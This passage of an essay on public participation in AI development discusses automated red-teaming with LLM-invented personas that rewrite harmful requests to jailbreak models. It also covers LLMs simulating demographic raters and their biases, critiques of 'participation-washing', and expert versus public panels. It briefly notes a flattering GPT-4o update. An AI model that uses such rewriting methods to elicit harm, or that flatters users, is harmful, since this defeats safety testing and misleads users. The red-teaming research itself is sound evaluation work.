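Software can also invent the testers. Existing tools have a language model rewrite a stock of harmful requests, combining different kinds of harm with different styles of attack. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added a description of a person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor, and had the model rewrite each request as that person might put it. The model could also generate a new persona, which replaced the current one if the model rated it at least as suitable for the request.

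In tests on six models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, this method succeeded more often than an existing tool that did not use personas, and its prompts stayed varied. The size of the gain depended on the type of persona and on the individual description.

A higher success rate does not show that the personas found what real yoga instructors would have found. GPT-4o both rewrote the requests and judged whether the attacks worked. If it did not recognise a local insult, it would be unlikely to write a prompt that elicited it, and it might judge an answer containing it to be harmless. Invented testers can cover more of what a model already knows about people, but they are least reliable on what it does not know, which is what developers most need outsiders to test.

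Deng and colleagues acknowledge that automated personas only approximate real perspectives, so they built a second tool in which people write the personas and edit the prompts. They tried it with 11 industry practitioners. The software's suggestions led the practitioners to lines of attack they would not have thought of, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. Practitioners were also more reluctant to escalate harmful content when the persona spoke in the first person. If that holds more widely, people asked to test as themselves could hold back more than people playing a fictional character.

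### Invented raters

A developer with too few Black raters, for example, might instead tell a model to rate text as a Black person would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested this approach with 23 open models, using texts that people of known background had already rated for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy. When the models were not told to adopt a background, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people.

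Naming a group changed the ratings, but often by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. The table shows results, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models tuned to follow instructions.

| Group and task | How the group's real ratings differ from the average | How naming the group moved the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White raters, offensiveness | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
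| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The women in the data found the texts about as offensive as everyone else did, but the models behaved as if women were more easily offended. The models also exaggerated a real difference for Black raters and reversed one for Asian raters. Telling a tuned model to answer as a Black person moved its offensiveness ratings further from those of real Black raters than giving it no background did. The added error was equivalent to moving about 30 percent of its ratings one step further from the real ones on the five-point scale.

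Occhipinti and colleagues summarize this as helping majority groups and hurting minorities, which fits their results for race and gender. It fits education less well, since naming a high-school education helped and naming a graduate degree hurt. They also found that base models moved closer to every group when told whom to imitate, so later tuning seems to cause the problem. Larger models were better at the task overall but gained no more from the demographic instruction than smaller ones did.

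Adding more detail about the person to a prompt does not reliably improve a model's agreement with human raters. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tested five small open models on five tasks, using every possible combination of the available details, such as age, race and politics. Agreement usually peaked at one to three details and fell when the prompt included them all. On the politeness task, four of the five models did best with no details.

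Part of that peak may come from the researchers' choice to report the best result for each number of details. Eight details make 28 possible pairs and 56 sets of three but only one complete set, and the best of 56 attempts will tend to beat a single attempt even if the details are useless. This can't explain the whole peak, because there are 70 sets of four and the peak usually came with fewer than four details.

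Some details did help the models rate toxicity. For one model, adding a person's politics and whether they were LGBTQ+ raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Simulated raters can therefore be useful, but a developer can find out whether they work for a given group and task only by comparing them with real people from that group. It makes more sense to use them to supplement a few hundred real ratings than to replace real ratings entirely. A developer that relies on simulated raters alone may record a model's stereotype of Black raters as their real opinions, which would hide the gap in its data.

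### Unpaid work and good publicity

Critics doubt that participation benefits the people who take part. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company presents the work people do for it as inclusion. Much of that work is unpaid or unnoticed. For example, a user who reports a bad answer improves the product but has no say in what the company does next.

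In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues also worry that companies may co-opt participation, and they ask who mainly gains from it. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. Community members recorded their speech to help it build software that understood their language, and the broadcaster kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to a technology company. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it answered to the people who took part.

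Paying participants meets part of this objection. The Korean red-teamers earned between $15 and $19 an hour, but the researchers argue that pay should reflect the emotional strain of the work and the knowledge people bring. Pay doesn't give participants influence, though, because a company can pay them well even if it has already decided to ignore their advice.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners and experts for *Going Public* (2023), a study of participation in commercial AI labs, and found that participants had little influence. Interviewees supported participation, but it was expensive, scattered across their companies and could easily become exploitative, and the companies had little incentive to be open about it. As a result, projects were piecemeal and gave participants no power to make decisions.

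This description still partly applies to the later trials. People's votes determined most of the content of Anthropic's public constitution, but it governed an experimental model. OpenAI's participants influenced the rules for models that hundreds of millions of people use, but they had less control than Anthropic's participants because the company chose which suggestions to accept.

Companies are accountable, legally and otherwise, for what their models do, and a panel of volunteers is not, so a company could hardly promise to adopt whatever a thousand strangers recommend about, say, instructions for making weapons. It could promise to follow a panel's decision on a few questions where any likely answer would be safe, such as Coyne's example of whether an assistant takes sides in a political controversy. For everything else, it could commit in advance to publishing each recommendation it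 rejects and its reasons, so that outsiders can at least see how much difference the panel made.

### Experts or a representative panel

Some critics of participation want fewer members of the public and more specialists. Randomly chosen adults know little about how people misuse models or how delusions develop. Trial users also approved the flattering GPT-4o update that some of OpenAI's experts had doubts about. OpenAI concluded from its survey that more consequential changes to the Model Spec would need expert input and further deliberation.

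Deliberation can supply some of the missing knowledge. In a citizens' jury, a small group of ordinary people hears evidence, questions specialists and discusses both before reaching a conclusion. In their trials, Anthropic and OpenAI collected votes or rankings from people who never spoke to one another. This let them include a thousand people instead of a few dozen, but the answers were first reactions. Nobody knows whether OpenAI's participants would have changed their minds about tailored political messages after an hour with someone who studies election manipulation.

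Experts can estimate how much more persuasive a tailored message is, or how often a chatbot's sexual content would reach children despite age checks. But they have no special authority on whether such risks are worth taking. Whether adults' freedom justifies the risk to children is a question of values, on which a psychologist's view counts for no more than a bus driver's. When experts alone decide, their values shape the decision along with their knowledge, and the surveys of AI experts suggest that their values differ a good deal from the public's on some questions.

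A representative panel may also be the wrong choice when a product mainly affects one group. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) call for outsiders to take part throughout an AI project, and point to guidance from Britain's Alan Turing Institute that starts by identifying the groups a system is most likely to harm. For a chatbot that screens benefit claims, this would mean consulting claimants before the average taxpayer. Schwartz and colleagues would then have red-teamers look for failures and use field tests to measure how often they happen in ordinary use. Field tests matter because people with experience of a harm can show that it is possible, as the Korean participants did in 45 minutes, but they cannot tell from their attacks how many users will encounter it.
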